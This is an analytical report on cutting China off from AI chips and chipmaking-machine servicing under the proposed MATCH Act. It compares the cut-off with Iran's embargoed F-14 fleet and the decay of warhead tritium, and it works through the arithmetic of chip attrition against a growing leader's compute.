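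## Cutting off repairs to chipmaking machines: the MATCH Act

SMIC can keep replacing China's failing AI chips only while its own machines work. The most important ones come from ASML, whose engineers also maintain them in Chinese fabs. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop that maintenance or require US permission for it. Without maintenance, the machines that make the chips would wear out too.

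### What the bill would do

Members of both parties introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or MATCH Act, in the House and the Senate on April 2, 2026. As introduced, it covers all immersion DUV machines, regardless of precision, and the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM stacks. Suppliers could send this equipment to China only if it was going to an existing foreign-owned fab.

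Some Chinese plants would lose much more, including any that make advanced chips and all those belonging to Huawei, SMIC, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker. Suppliers would need a license to send these plants anything subject to American export law, including foreign products with any American content, and the government would refuse to grant one. The same would apply to servicing the machines the plants already have. The bill defines servicing to include calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

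Because the bill includes toolmakers, it would make it harder to build substitute machines as well as to repair old ones. Aishengna, which builds China's new immersion machines, gets some critical parts from Japan.

Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. If they did not, the United States would impose its own rules on their companies, on the grounds that the companies' machines contain American technology. The United States used similar reasoning to end TSMC's work for Huawei in 2020. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the US government could fine a company that disobeyed, cut it off from American technology or seize its assets.

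### From a ban to a license

Allies and technology companies objected, and within two weeks the bill's House sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, had drafted a narrower version. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) reported that the new version kept the countrywide restriction on immersion DUV machines but dropped many others. The text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), also gave allies more time. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 36 to 8 on April 22, with one further amendment, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

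| | As introduced, April 2 | Committee substitute, April 22 | Compromise reported in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days, extendable by 90 | 240 days, extendable by 60 | 150 days |
| Servicing machines in the listed plants | license required, to be refused | license required, no set policy | American permission required |
| Expiry | after five years | after five years | not reported |

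Under the substitute, the Commerce Department would presume denial of licenses to ship spare parts to a listed plant, but not of licenses to service machines. It could thus let an ASML engineer recalibrate a machine but refuse to let ASML replace the machine's laser. The department, whose export chief pressed his staff to approve H200 sales more quickly, would also have wide discretion over how fast China's machines wore out.

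### Where the bill stands

The MATCH Act was not law as of December 5, 2026. Its supporters want to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. In July, sources expected the Senate's version to include it, along with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. But that version had just stalled. On July 14, a motion to move toward debating it failed, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own version on July 22, by 216 votes to 212.

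Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last the sponsors needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures in the defense bill and were expected to release its text within days. Both chambers would then have to pass the bill, and the president would have to sign it.

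Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the bill. Congress could still remove it. Last year Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied to have a similar measure on chip sales removed. If the president signed the bill at the end of December, the 150 days would run out at the end of May 2027.

### What a lithography machine needs

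An immersion DUV machine gets its light from an excimer laser, which sends electric pulses through a gas containing argon and fluorine. The pulses wear down the electrodes and contaminate the gas, so engineers have to replace both. The light also slowly damages the lenses and windows it passes through.

The machine has to align each pattern on the wafer to within a few nanometers of the one below. Its moving stages, sensors and lenses drift, so engineers measure test wafers and adjust the hardware and software to correct the drift. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, which makes etching and deposition machines, keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs for this work.

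A machine that isn't maintained would probably lose precision before it stopped working. Advanced chips should be affected first, because multiple patterning tolerates very little misalignment. The same machine could still print chips for cars and household appliances.

### How soon would output fall?

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how fast a fab's output falls once the toolmakers stop servicing its machines. The available estimates come without supporting data. ChinaTalk writes that some unnamed experts expect all the affected machines to be inoperable within a year. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, estimates that yields would deteriorate after 12 to 18 months and gives no source. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, writes that the bill could make Huawei's machines obsolete "within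 a few years". These estimates may not conflict, since a fab's yield could fall long before its last machine stopped.

Existing rules provide a partial test of a repair cut-off. They already bar American toolmakers such as KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials from servicing their machines in China's advanced fabs, yet Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow by a third in 2026. Losing some of its service engineers evidently did not cripple SMIC. But the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies maintain the lithography machines and much of the other equipment. Chinese companies also make good substitutes for many etching and deposition machines, though they have no proven substitute for ASML's scanners.

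China would also keep many of the people who do the maintenance. ChinaTalk found that ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit most of their field engineers in China, some through Chinese subcontractors. These engineers could go on fixing the machines for a new employer at higher pay. But some specialized jobs require staff from the Netherlands, and local engineers might struggle with faults that ASML's designers would normally diagnose.

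Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers usually come from ASML's American subsidiary Cymer or from Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser might supply alternatives, and ChinaTalk describes a flourishing trade in unauthorized parts for chipmaking machines. Foreign-owned fabs in China would still receive parts legally, and some of those parts could end up in Chinese-owned fabs. Fabs could also strip some machines to repair others, and engineers in Shenzhen have already used parts from old ASML machines for the EUV prototype. But no one has shown that Chinese lasers and copied parts can keep an ASML machine accurate enough for 7-nanometer chips.

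Fabs can also stock up before the rules take effect. According to IO+, CXMT and YMTC have already stored enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Huawei's experience suggests that the size of a stockpile depends on whether suppliers can still take orders, and the MATCH Act would let them do so for another five months. Both House versions would require anyone who extended the deadline to report on measures against stockpiling.

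### How few machines would be enough

Chinese fabs are thought to be running more than 300 ASML DUV machines, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), citing the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. China bought over $13 billion worth between 2024 and early 2026. The total number of ASML machines is probably higher, since older models stay in use for decades.

China would need very few of these machines to replace AI chips as they failed, perhaps six even at a 10 percent attrition rate. The table shows how long it would take for 300 machines to fall to six if the same share broke down permanently each year and China moved its AI production to the ones that still worked.

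| Machines lost each year | Working after five years | Years until six are left |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 98 | 17.5 |
| 50 percent | 9 | 5.6 |
| 90 percent | none | 1.7 |

These loss rates are assumptions, and the calculation simplifies in other ways. If only a third of the machines were precise enough for 7-nanometer work, the decline at 50 percent a year would take four years instead of 5.6. Etching machines and other equipment would also have to keep working. But a government that gave AI chips priority could sustain their supply long after most of its machines had failed. Because other users would run short first, a repair ban could seriously damage the production of phones, cars and medical devices before it reduced the number of working AI chips.

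The effect on growth would come sooner. China's advanced fabs currently add chips much faster than old ones fail, and any loss of capacity would slow that expansion and lower China's share of world compute. If the machines did stop within a year, as ChinaTalk's unnamed experts expect, China would have to rely on its existing chips, which would still take years to wear out, until its own lithography machines were ready.

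### The case for the bill and the case against

Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and supports the act, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China could not make its own chips without these machines and probably would not be able to for years. John Moolenaar, another supporter, who chairs the House committee on China, told Het Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build an industry that eventually pushed ASML out. American toolmakers have a commercial reason to support the act, because they want their foreign competitors to face the same restrictions they do.

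China provided 33 percent of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, according to IO+, and ASML expects a share of about 20 percent this year. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Estimates usually put servicing in China at only $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, or 3 to 4 percent of revenue, so his figure probably includes lost machine sales. Dassen has also said that limiting sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). His argument serves ASML's interests, but it is plausible because Chinese fabs would lose their main reason to avoid domestic machines.

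The Dutch government rejected the bill in November. It objects mainly to the attempt to apply American law to a Dutch company, which a foreign ministry spokesperson called "unacceptable between partners". It would rather decide on licenses case by case. The Netherlands itself restricted some DUV exports in 2023, so the dispute is partly about who decides.

Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which China's state news agency, Xinhua, summarizes a POLITICO report. Germany has its own stake because Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt supply chains worldwide.

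The United States lost a similar dispute in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop working on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to continue, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk expects less resistance this time, because Europe regarded the pipeline as vital to its energy supply, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens company profits. The Netherlands and Japan have also negotiated over such controls for years and have tacitly accepted American jurisdiction in some smuggling cases.

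### How China could retaliate

Beijing's most obvious response would be to restrict exports of critical raw materials. IO+ reports that observers expect further limits on sales to the United States and Europe. Such limits could hurt many industries unrelated to chips. China could impose them at once, while the cut-off would damage its fabs gradually, over months or years. The governments that joined in would therefore suffer much of the harm before they saw much of the benefit.

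China could also respond under decrees it adopted this year, which threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then be punished in China for obeying an American ban on servicing, or in the United States for honoring its Chinese contracts. Beijing denounced the bill again in July, when senators moved to attach it to the defense bill, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

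ChinaTalk suggests that China might retaliate less against a law than against a presidential order, because the president could tell Chinese negotiators that Congress had left him no choice. China might not accept that argument, particularly if he had signed the law.

China could also retaliate inside its fabs. Once it had no prospect of further service from ASML, it would have little reason to respect the company's patents or contracts. Critics quoted by IO+ warn that chipmakers could take their scanners apart, modify them and copy them. They would lose some working machines, but Chinese engineers might learn how to build new ones.

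### Holding the coalition together

At least four governments would have to cooperate for the machines to decay. ASML is in the Netherlands, Gigaphoton and Tokyo Electron are in Japan, Zeiss is in Germany, and Cymer and many smaller suppliers are in the United States. A single country that refused could not supply everything a scanner needs, but it might supply the part that was holding up repairs.

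A late defection would do more damage than an early one. A scanner idle for lack of a laser can run again when a new one arrives, unless someone has stripped it for parts. If a supplier resumed sales after four years, China might restore many of its machines within months. A burned-out AI chip usually can't be revived this way. The controller would therefore have to keep withholding parts until China had no machines worth repairing, or until it had achieved its aim by other means.

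If each of the four governments had a 5 percent chance of giving up the policy in any year, independently of the others, the chance that all four would keep to it would be 36 percent over five years (0.95²⁰) and 13 percent over ten. In practice their decisions would not be independent. American pressure could keep the others from giving up the policy, but they might all resume servicing if a new American president lost interest.

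The MATCH Act would make American policy more stable. A president could not lift the controls alone, and the government would have to reimpose American rules within 60 days of concluding that an ally had weakened its own. But both House versions expire after five years, and the Commerce Department could weaken the policy much earlier by granting service licenses generously. If China lost half of its machines each year, it would still have about nine when the law expired, more than it would need to replace its failing AI chips.

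Shared control also makes the method harder to abuse. An American government that wanted to use it for domination would need Dutch, German and Japanese companies to cooperate for years, and their governments could refuse if they thought they might be the next targets. This protection would be weaker if Washington could compel their cooperation, as the MATCH Act is designed to do.

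## Two older cases of decay without replacement: Iran's F-14s and tritium in warheads

No country's AI chips or chipmaking machines have yet gone decades without replacements, but two military technologies offer longer records of what happens when supply stops. Iran has had no legal source of parts for its American F-14 fighters since 1979, and in 1988 the United States stopped making tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts nuclear warheads. Iran's treatment of the fighters affects how fast they wear out, whereas tritium decays at a fixed rate.

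### Iran's F-14s

Iran was a close American ally when it ordered 30 F-14s in January 1974. According to The Space Review, it later raised the order to 80, with spare parts and replacement engines for ten years. The United States had delivered 79 by the 1979 revolution, after which it cut off parts, upgrades and technical support.

Later published counts of the fleet measure different things. The counts in the table come from National Security Journal, The National Interest's *Made in USA* (2019), Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why*, Trench Art and Michigan Public (2026).

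| Date | Aircraft | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 79 | delivered |
| Mid-1980s | 15–20 | ready for combat at any one time |
| 1988 | 68 | survived the war with Iraq, flyable or not |
| 2019 | about 24 | in operation |
| Early 2024 | up to 10 | in Iran's possession, condition unknown |
| June 2025 | about 48, of which 12 active | surviving and usually flying |
| March 2026 | possibly none | flyable after Israeli strikes, unconfirmed |

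The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with four dozen survivors a year later, unless it leaves out grounded aircraft. The other figures suggest a steep fall followed by a long plateau. Within about six years, Iran could use only a quarter or less of its F-14s at any one time. The number it could use then stayed between roughly 10 and 25 for four decades. The early fall was less severe than it looks, because the F-14 needs so much maintenance that even a well-supplied air force never has its whole fleet ready.

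Combat explains little of that fall. Iran lost eight F-14s in the 1980–88 war by one estimate (The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force*) and 12 to 16 by another (The National Interest's *What Do Iran and Top Gun Have in Common?*). Even if Iran had lost all 16 by the mid-1980s, it would have had 63 left, so more than 40 were grounded for other reasons, including missing parts. Iran had also lost its American contractors and purged many of the officers who ran the fleet, which may be why a ten-year order of spares did not keep the fleet flying.

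After the war the number of airframes fell slowly, from 68 to 48 over 37 years, or about 1 percent a year, although many of the 48 were useful only for parts. In June 2025 Israel bombed at least two F-14s in Tehran, possibly derelicts. If its strikes in March 2026 did destroy the last flyable ones, bombing ended a fleet that had survived more than 45 years of embargo. It is still unclear how many remain, according to 19FortyFive.

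### Salvage, smuggling and rest

Iranian mechanics dismantled some F-14s to keep others in the air, and Iranian engineers copied parts and made them at home, Asianet Newsable reports. Salvage works best when the owner also flies less. Suppose a vital part lasts ten years in regular use and Iran has 68 of them, one in each surviving aircraft. If all 68 aircraft fly, the parts are gone in ten years. If only 17 fly and the rest serve as donors, the same parts last

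68 × 10 / 17 = 40 years

The calculation assumes that parts do not age on the shelf, which is too optimistic for rubber seals and old electronics. But it shows how a fleet can shrink quickly and then stay the same size for decades.

Smugglers supplied much of the rest, and one of their best sources was the United States, which had imposed the embargo. The US government also sold Iran F-14 parts itself in the 1980s, in the secret arms deals known as the Iran-Contra affair. Arms dealers later bought surplus parts from the American government and sold them to Iran, according to Jalopnik. The Pentagon closed this route only after the US Navy had retired its own F-14s. It banned all sales of F-14 parts in January 2007 and paid a contractor at least $900,000 to destroy old aircraft, National Security Journal reports.

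That remedy was possible because only two countries had ever flown the F-14. Iran's F-4 and F-5 fighters were in use around the world, so parts were always for sale somewhere. Yet in 2015 Iran could fly fewer than half of its roughly 40 aircraft of each type at any time, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2015). The wider black market did not obviously keep a larger share of them flying than of the F-14s. AI chips are more like the F-5 than the F-14, since millions are spread across many countries and no government could shred them all.

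StrategyPage also found that many Iranian warplanes could fly only for short periods. According to Task & Purpose, by the 2010s Iran was increasingly using its F-14s for training and limited service, while its stock of Phoenix missiles for them dwindled. Iran had received only 284 of the 714 Phoenixes it ordered. An aircraft can therefore count as flyable and still be of little use in a war.

The embargo also gave other buyers a reason to avoid American weapons. The Danish lawmaker Rasmus Jarlov has argued that Denmark should do so where it can, because Washington could disable its planes by withholding parts. A controller that cuts off one customer's chips should expect others to look for a different supplier.

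### A warhead ingredient that decays

Tritium is a heavy form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12.3 years, so 5.5 percent of any supply decays into helium each year. Most American warheads hold a few grams of it in a small steel bottle. Just before detonation, the bottle releases tritium and deuterium, another form of hydrogen, into the hollow core of plutonium or uranium. As the core begins to explode, the two gases fuse and release neutrons that make far more of the core split. According to *Dealing with the civilian/military ambivalence toward tritium* (Kalinowski, 2004), the arsenal's total yield would fall about tenfold without tritium.

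The military has to replace each bottle before the tritium falls below the amount the warhead needs. The environmental group NRDC worked out the intervals from public data in a draft report. Cochran, Paine and Norris (1991), in *Awash in Tritium*, estimated that a bottle stays in a warhead for 6.7 years on average. A warhead that needs at least 3 grams must therefore start with

3 × e^(0.0565 × 6.7) ≈ 4.4 grams

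where 0.0565 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life they used, 12.26 years. If nobody refilled the bottles, every warhead of this kind would fall below its minimum within about seven years of its last refill.

Pooling the gas avoids that cliff. Technicians can empty the bottles of a retired warhead, filter out the helium and use the tritium elsewhere. Retiring one warhead in 18 each year yields enough to keep the other 17 full. Cochran and colleagues note that if every warhead needed the same amount, the number a country could maintain would fall exactly as fast as its tritium:

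N(t) = N₀ × e^(−0.0565t)

N₀ is the number of warheads when production stops, and t is the number of years since then. An arsenal of 23,000, the American total in early 1988, would drop to about 13,000 after ten years and 4,200 after thirty.

### The tritium factor

On September 2, 1988, J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, proposed in *Science* with Paul Leventhal and several other co-authors that this decay be used as a "forcing function" in talks on nuclear reductions. The United States and the Soviet Union would both stop making tritium and reduce their arsenals at the pace of its decay, according to *The Tritium Factor*, the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' summary of a workshop on the idea. Tritium decays at 5.5 percent a year, so each side would have to halve its arsenal roughly every 12 years.

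*Tritium Matters* (Loy, 2024) traces the idea back to a 1981 report by Alfred Peaslee of Los Alamos, who meant it as a warning. Peaslee calculated that a halt in tritium production would, in about a decade, disable half of the warheads that used it. The Department of Energy, which makes American warheads, was just as hostile to the proposal. In a June 1988 memo, it called the proposal "dangerously simplistic" and objected that tritium's many legitimate uses would make worldwide regulation very complex.

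The department had a point about civilian supply. Kalinowski writes that in the early 1990s a Canadian utility planned to extract about 2.5 kilograms of tritium a year from its power reactors. Like a flow of smuggled chips, that supply could sustain a stock despite losses. With tritium decaying at about 5.5 percent a year, the stock would be about 45 kilograms (2.5 / 0.055), nearly half of the 97 kilograms that Cochran and colleagues estimate the American arsenal needed in 1988. One civilian plant could therefore have offset much of the reduction that decay would have forced. Kalinowski and Colschen later proposed putting all civilian facilities that make or handle tritium under international control (*International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, 1995).

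### What happened when production stopped

The United States stopped making tritium in 1988 without a treaty, when the government shut down all three of its production reactors, at Savannah River in South Carolina, largely because of safety problems. Some members of Congress feared the shutdown would be a form of unilateral disarmament, and officials warned that a tritium shortage could begin as early as the summer of 1989.

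It did not. The government was still extracting tritium from lithium it had already irradiated, and it had other options. The Los Angeles Times article *Tritium Supply Called Enough for Defense Needs* lists taking tritium from other weapons, refilling bottles only partway, and buying tritium from Britain, France or Canada. Retiring old warheads eventually solved the problem. The table compares the formula's results with the stockpile figures in Cochran and colleagues' report.

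| Year | Warheads the remaining tritium could support | Actual or planned stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Mid-1991 | 19,000 | about 19,000 |
| 2000 | 11,700 | about 12,000, as planned in 1991 |
| 2010 | 6,600 | 4,000, if a second arms treaty succeeded |

The cuts followed the decay curve almost exactly, but decay did not cause them. The Cold War was ending, and both governments wanted fewer weapons. Cochran and colleagues accused the Department of Energy of exaggerating the urgency of restarting a reactor by adding a five-year tritium reserve to its requirements in 1990. Later plans supported their accusation. By 1993 the government planned to cut the stockpile by about 75 percent from its 1988 level, according to GAO's *Nuclear Materials* (1993), a report by Congress's audit office. The formula implies that tritium for the remaining quarter would have lasted until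 about 2012.

The United States had still made no new tritium for weapons by November 2001, more than 13 years after the shutdown. *The Department of Energy's Tritium Production Program* (Rowberg, 2001) put the deadline for a new source at 2005, or 2011 if the deeper cuts took effect. The government resumed production in the 2000s at Watts Bar, a civilian power plant in Tennessee, where operators place rods of lithium pellets among the fuel. *Beyond Byproduct* (Loy, 2025) gives the production target for 2025 as about 1.9 kilograms, for some 3,700 warheads.

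So tritium decay was never really tested as a forcing function. The Soviet Union had not agreed to anything. Decay did not constrain the United States while it wanted fewer warheads, and it built a new source of tritium when it needed one.

### How AI chips compare

| | F-14s | Tritium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can care slow the decay? | yes, especially flying less | no | partly, mainly through cooling |
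| Can the owner salvage parts? | yes, from grounded aircraft | yes, all that has not decayed | circuit-board parts, but not a dead processor |
| Can the target make substitutes? | some parts, never a new aircraft | yes, with a reactor | China can; most countries can't |
| Does the stock stay useful as rivals advance? | less and less in combat | yes | yes for many tasks, less in direct competition |

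Tritium decays at close to the middle estimate for AI chips, 5 percent a year, which would leave half of a stock after 13.5 years. But tritium decays equally fast in every country, which made it attractive for a treaty, whereas chips last longer when kept cool, as on the Titan supercomputer. If two powers stopped making chips and let their stocks wear down, the one with better-cooled data centers would gain on the other every year.

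Advocates of a tritium freeze also see its slowness as an advantage. An essay published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, argues that a gradual start would give governments time to see a treaty working and build confidence in inspections. That holds when both sides have agreed to shrink their arsenals, but the target of a hostile cut-off would use the same years to build its own supply.

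China is closer to the United States of 1988 than to Iran in its access to substitutes, because it already makes AI chips. A country without fabs is more like Iran, which could copy some F-14 parts but never built a whole aircraft. Such a country would find repairs harder than Iran did, because an AI chip has few parts that a workshop could replace.

A warhead destroys the same target whatever weapons its owner's rivals have. The F-14 aged better than most fighters of its time, and in 2019 The National Interest still counted it among the world's most capable because of its range and radar. Better algorithms keep increasing what old AI chips can do, an advantage that neither warheads nor F-14s have.

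A country's computing power should fall more gradually at first than Iran's F-14 fleet did, because a single missing component can ground a whole fighter, whereas a data center that loses one GPU still has the others. Neither the steep fall nor the long plateau in the F-14 record should be read as a forecast for computing power.

The plateau depended on resting the jets, and rest does much less for chips. An enemy has to plan for an F-14 that flies only once a month, because it can still take off in a crisis, but a chip computes nothing while it is switched off. Even if rest stopped all wear, running a quarter of the chips for four times as long would produce no more computation in total and would take years longer. Judging by Blue Waters, rest may not stop the wear either. A government might still store some chips as spares or for an emergency, but it could not keep its computing useful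 for 40 years by rationing, as Iran did with its fighters.

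## How long a total cut-off would take: a worked calculation

Forecasting computing power takes more assumptions than forecasting tritium, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose a coalition of every leading-edge supplier stops selling China AI chips, memory, chipmaking machines and spare parts in January 2027. China is the hardest target, and the only one with enough published estimates for a calculation.

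| Input | Value | Measured or assumed? |
|---|---|---|
| China's stock at the start | 3.4 million H100 equivalents | estimated from imports, smuggling and Huawei's output |
| Attrition rate | 2, 5 or 10 percent a year | assumed, based on records from American machines |
| Chinese production without foreign memory | 500,000 H100 equivalents a year | estimated for 2026, assumed to continue |
| Growth of the leader's compute | 2.6-fold a year | estimated for the whole world over one year, assumed for the leader |
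| Algorithmic progress | 3-fold a year | the low end of published estimates |
| Hardware generation | one to two years | observed in Nvidia's past releases, assumed to continue |

The 3.4 million figure starts from a stock of 1.9 million H100 equivalents, and a rough check gives a similar number. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That is about 1 million H100 equivalents. Adding the 660,000 that smugglers probably brought in gives about 1.7 million.

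### If no new chips arrive

In the harshest case, China's own fabs stop as well and nobody smuggles in a single chip. The stock after t years is then

S(t) = S₀ × (1 − a)^t

where S₀ is the stock at the start and a the attrition rate. The starting size has no effect on how long the stock takes to halve.

| Attrition rate | Left after five years | Time until half is left | Time until a tenth is left | Hardware generations until half is left |
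|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 90 percent | 34 years | 114 years | 17–34 |
| 5 percent | 77 percent | 13.5 years | 45 years | 7–14 |
| 10 percent | 59 percent | 6.6 years | 22 years | 3–7 |
| 30 percent | 17 percent | 1.9 years | 6.5 years | 1–2 |

The last row uses the rate from Epoch AI's economic model GATE, which Titan's records do not support. At that rate, China would lose half its chips by the end of 2028. Losing half would take until the summer of 2033 at the highest rate that operators' records support, and until mid-2040 at the middle rate.

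### Chips that age together

The formula assumes that a chip is as likely to fail in its first year as in its tenth. A Weibull curve can describe chips that fail more often as they age, as Titan's did:

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−(t/η)^k)

Here k is the shape, which sets how steeply the risk rises with age, and η is the age by which 63 percent of the chips have failed. The table uses a shape of 5, roughly what Min and colleagues' estimates imply for the Titan GPUs that lost their connection to the main processor. It uses an η of 14.5 years so that half the chips fail within 13.5 years, as they would at a constant failure rate of 5 percent a year.

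| Years after the cut-off | Left at a constant 5 percent a year | Left if risk rises with age |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77 percent | 99.5 percent |
| 10 | 60 percent | 86 percent |
| 15 | 46 percent | 31 percent |
| 20 | 36 percent | 1 percent |

A coalition that reviewed its policy in 2032 would find that the target had lost half a percent of its chips, and might well give up. The target could misread the same evidence and put off building substitutes.

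A real stock would fall less abruptly because its chips differ in age and design. Chips bought before the cut-off would also reach the steep part of the curve sooner, but this would probably shift the dates by only a year or two because nearly half of China's stock arrived in 2026. No published data show that current AI chips age this way.

A defect in part of the stock is easier to imagine, because Titan had one. Suppose 22 percent of a new stock has a similar flaw, the same share as Titan's older GPUs with recorded failures. The flawed chips mostly fail at around 3.5 years old, while the others fail at 2 percent a year. After two years 96 percent of the chips still work, and after four years 77 percent. Once the flawed chips are gone, the decline slows to 2 percent a year again. Such a defect could give a controller a sudden drop in working chips, but the controller could not plan on having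 one.

### The inflow that stops the decline

China's fabs would not stop on the day imports did. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei makes about 500,000 H100 equivalents a year. That is more than the break-even inflow, which would just replace China's failures: 170,000 a year at 5 percent attrition and 340,000 at 10 percent. With a constant inflow I, the stock after t years is

S(t) = I/a + (S₀ − I/a) × (1 − a)^t

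At 5 percent attrition, China's stock would therefore grow to about 6 million by 2037 and continue toward a ceiling of 10 million. At 10 percent, it would reach 4.4 million by 2037, with a ceiling of 5 million. A cut-off that leaves Chinese production intact does not cause an absolute reversal at any attrition rate the evidence supports.

Halving the stock within ten years would be much harder than reaching the break-even point. At 5 percent annual attrition it would be impossible even with no inflow, because 60 percent of the chips would still work after ten years. At 10 percent, the coalition would have to hold China's inflow below about 79,000 H100 equivalents a year, a twentieth of what China gained in 2026.

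The coalition could also withhold parts and service from Chinese fabs, as the MATCH Act would. Nobody knows how fast output would then fall. Suppose China makes 500,000 H100 equivalents in 2027 and its output halves every year after that. It would add a million in total. At 5 percent attrition, its stock would peak at 3.8 million at the end of 2028, return to its starting level in early 2032, and take 19 years instead of 13.5 to fall to half that level. At 10 percent attrition, it would fall to half in 9.5 years instead of 6.5.

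The middle case is a problem for the coalition, because the early 2030s are also a reasonable guess for when China will make 7-nanometer chips on its own machines. China's stock could have only just fallen back to its 2027 level when production started to recover.

A country without fabs would need only a small amount of smuggling to maintain its stock of chips. If it had 50,000 H100s and lost 5 percent a year, it would have to smuggle in 2,500 H100 equivalents a year, or about 140 servers with eight Nvidia B200s each.

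### Falling behind a growing leader

China's position relative to the leader would worsen much sooner. The 2.6-fold growth rate comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. It is a single year's growth in worldwide computing capacity, counted in 8-bit operations and based on chip sales. Applying it to the United States for years to come assumes that the country keeps roughly its present share and that the building boom continues.

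In Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson found that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge after ChatGPT. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 and that OpenAI's computing power has grown around fourfold a year. By contrast, the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports covers only the compute sold each quarter. If those sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, because older chips become a negligible part of it.

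If the leader's compute grows by a factor g each year and the target gets no new chips, the time until the target's compute has fallen to a tenth of its former size relative to the leader's is

t = ln 10 / ln(g / (1 − a))

| Leader's yearly growth | No failures | 5 percent attrition | 10 percent attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years |
| 3.3-fold | 1.9 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
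| 2.6-fold | 2.4 years | 2.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 5.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 1.2-fold | 12.6 years | 9.9 years | 8.0 years |
| none | never | 45 years | 22 years |

At recent growth rates, the tenfold fall takes one or two hardware generations, and chip failures and Chinese production make little difference. If China kept adding 500,000 H100 equivalents a year, the fall would take 2.6 years instead of 2.3. Similarly, Epoch AI expects that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of new chips could fall from just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1 percent in 2028, even though Huawei would be making more.

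Some of this decline would happen without a cut-off. China's stock grew by about 80 percent in 2026, while the world's was growing 2.6-fold a year. If both rates continued, China's share of the world's stock would fall to a tenth of its current level in about 6.3 years. The cut-off would bring that forward by about four years.

The gap would widen faster for AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. By Li's second measure, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year. At that rate, a target without new chips would fall tenfold behind in a year and a half.

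The lower rows of the table show the risk of extending these rates far into the future. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that quarterly additions of compute grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown much more slowly since. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July. If growth slowed to 20 percent a year, the cut-off would have to last about a decade to produce the same gap.

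### Better algorithms on fewer chips

A target's effective compute, which counts algorithmic gains as well as chips, rises whenever its yearly gain in efficiency exceeds

1 / (1 − a) − 1

That is 2 percent at the low attrition rate, 5.3 percent at the middle rate and 11 percent at the high rate. Even the lowest estimate Barnett cites, a threefold improvement, is a gain of 200 percent a year.

Recent evidence does not suggest that progress is slowing. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) compared how well 13 OpenAI models predicted code that OpenAI had kept out of training. Since early 2026, the models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computing power and better data also reduce this error, so only part of the acceleration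 may come from algorithms. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years.

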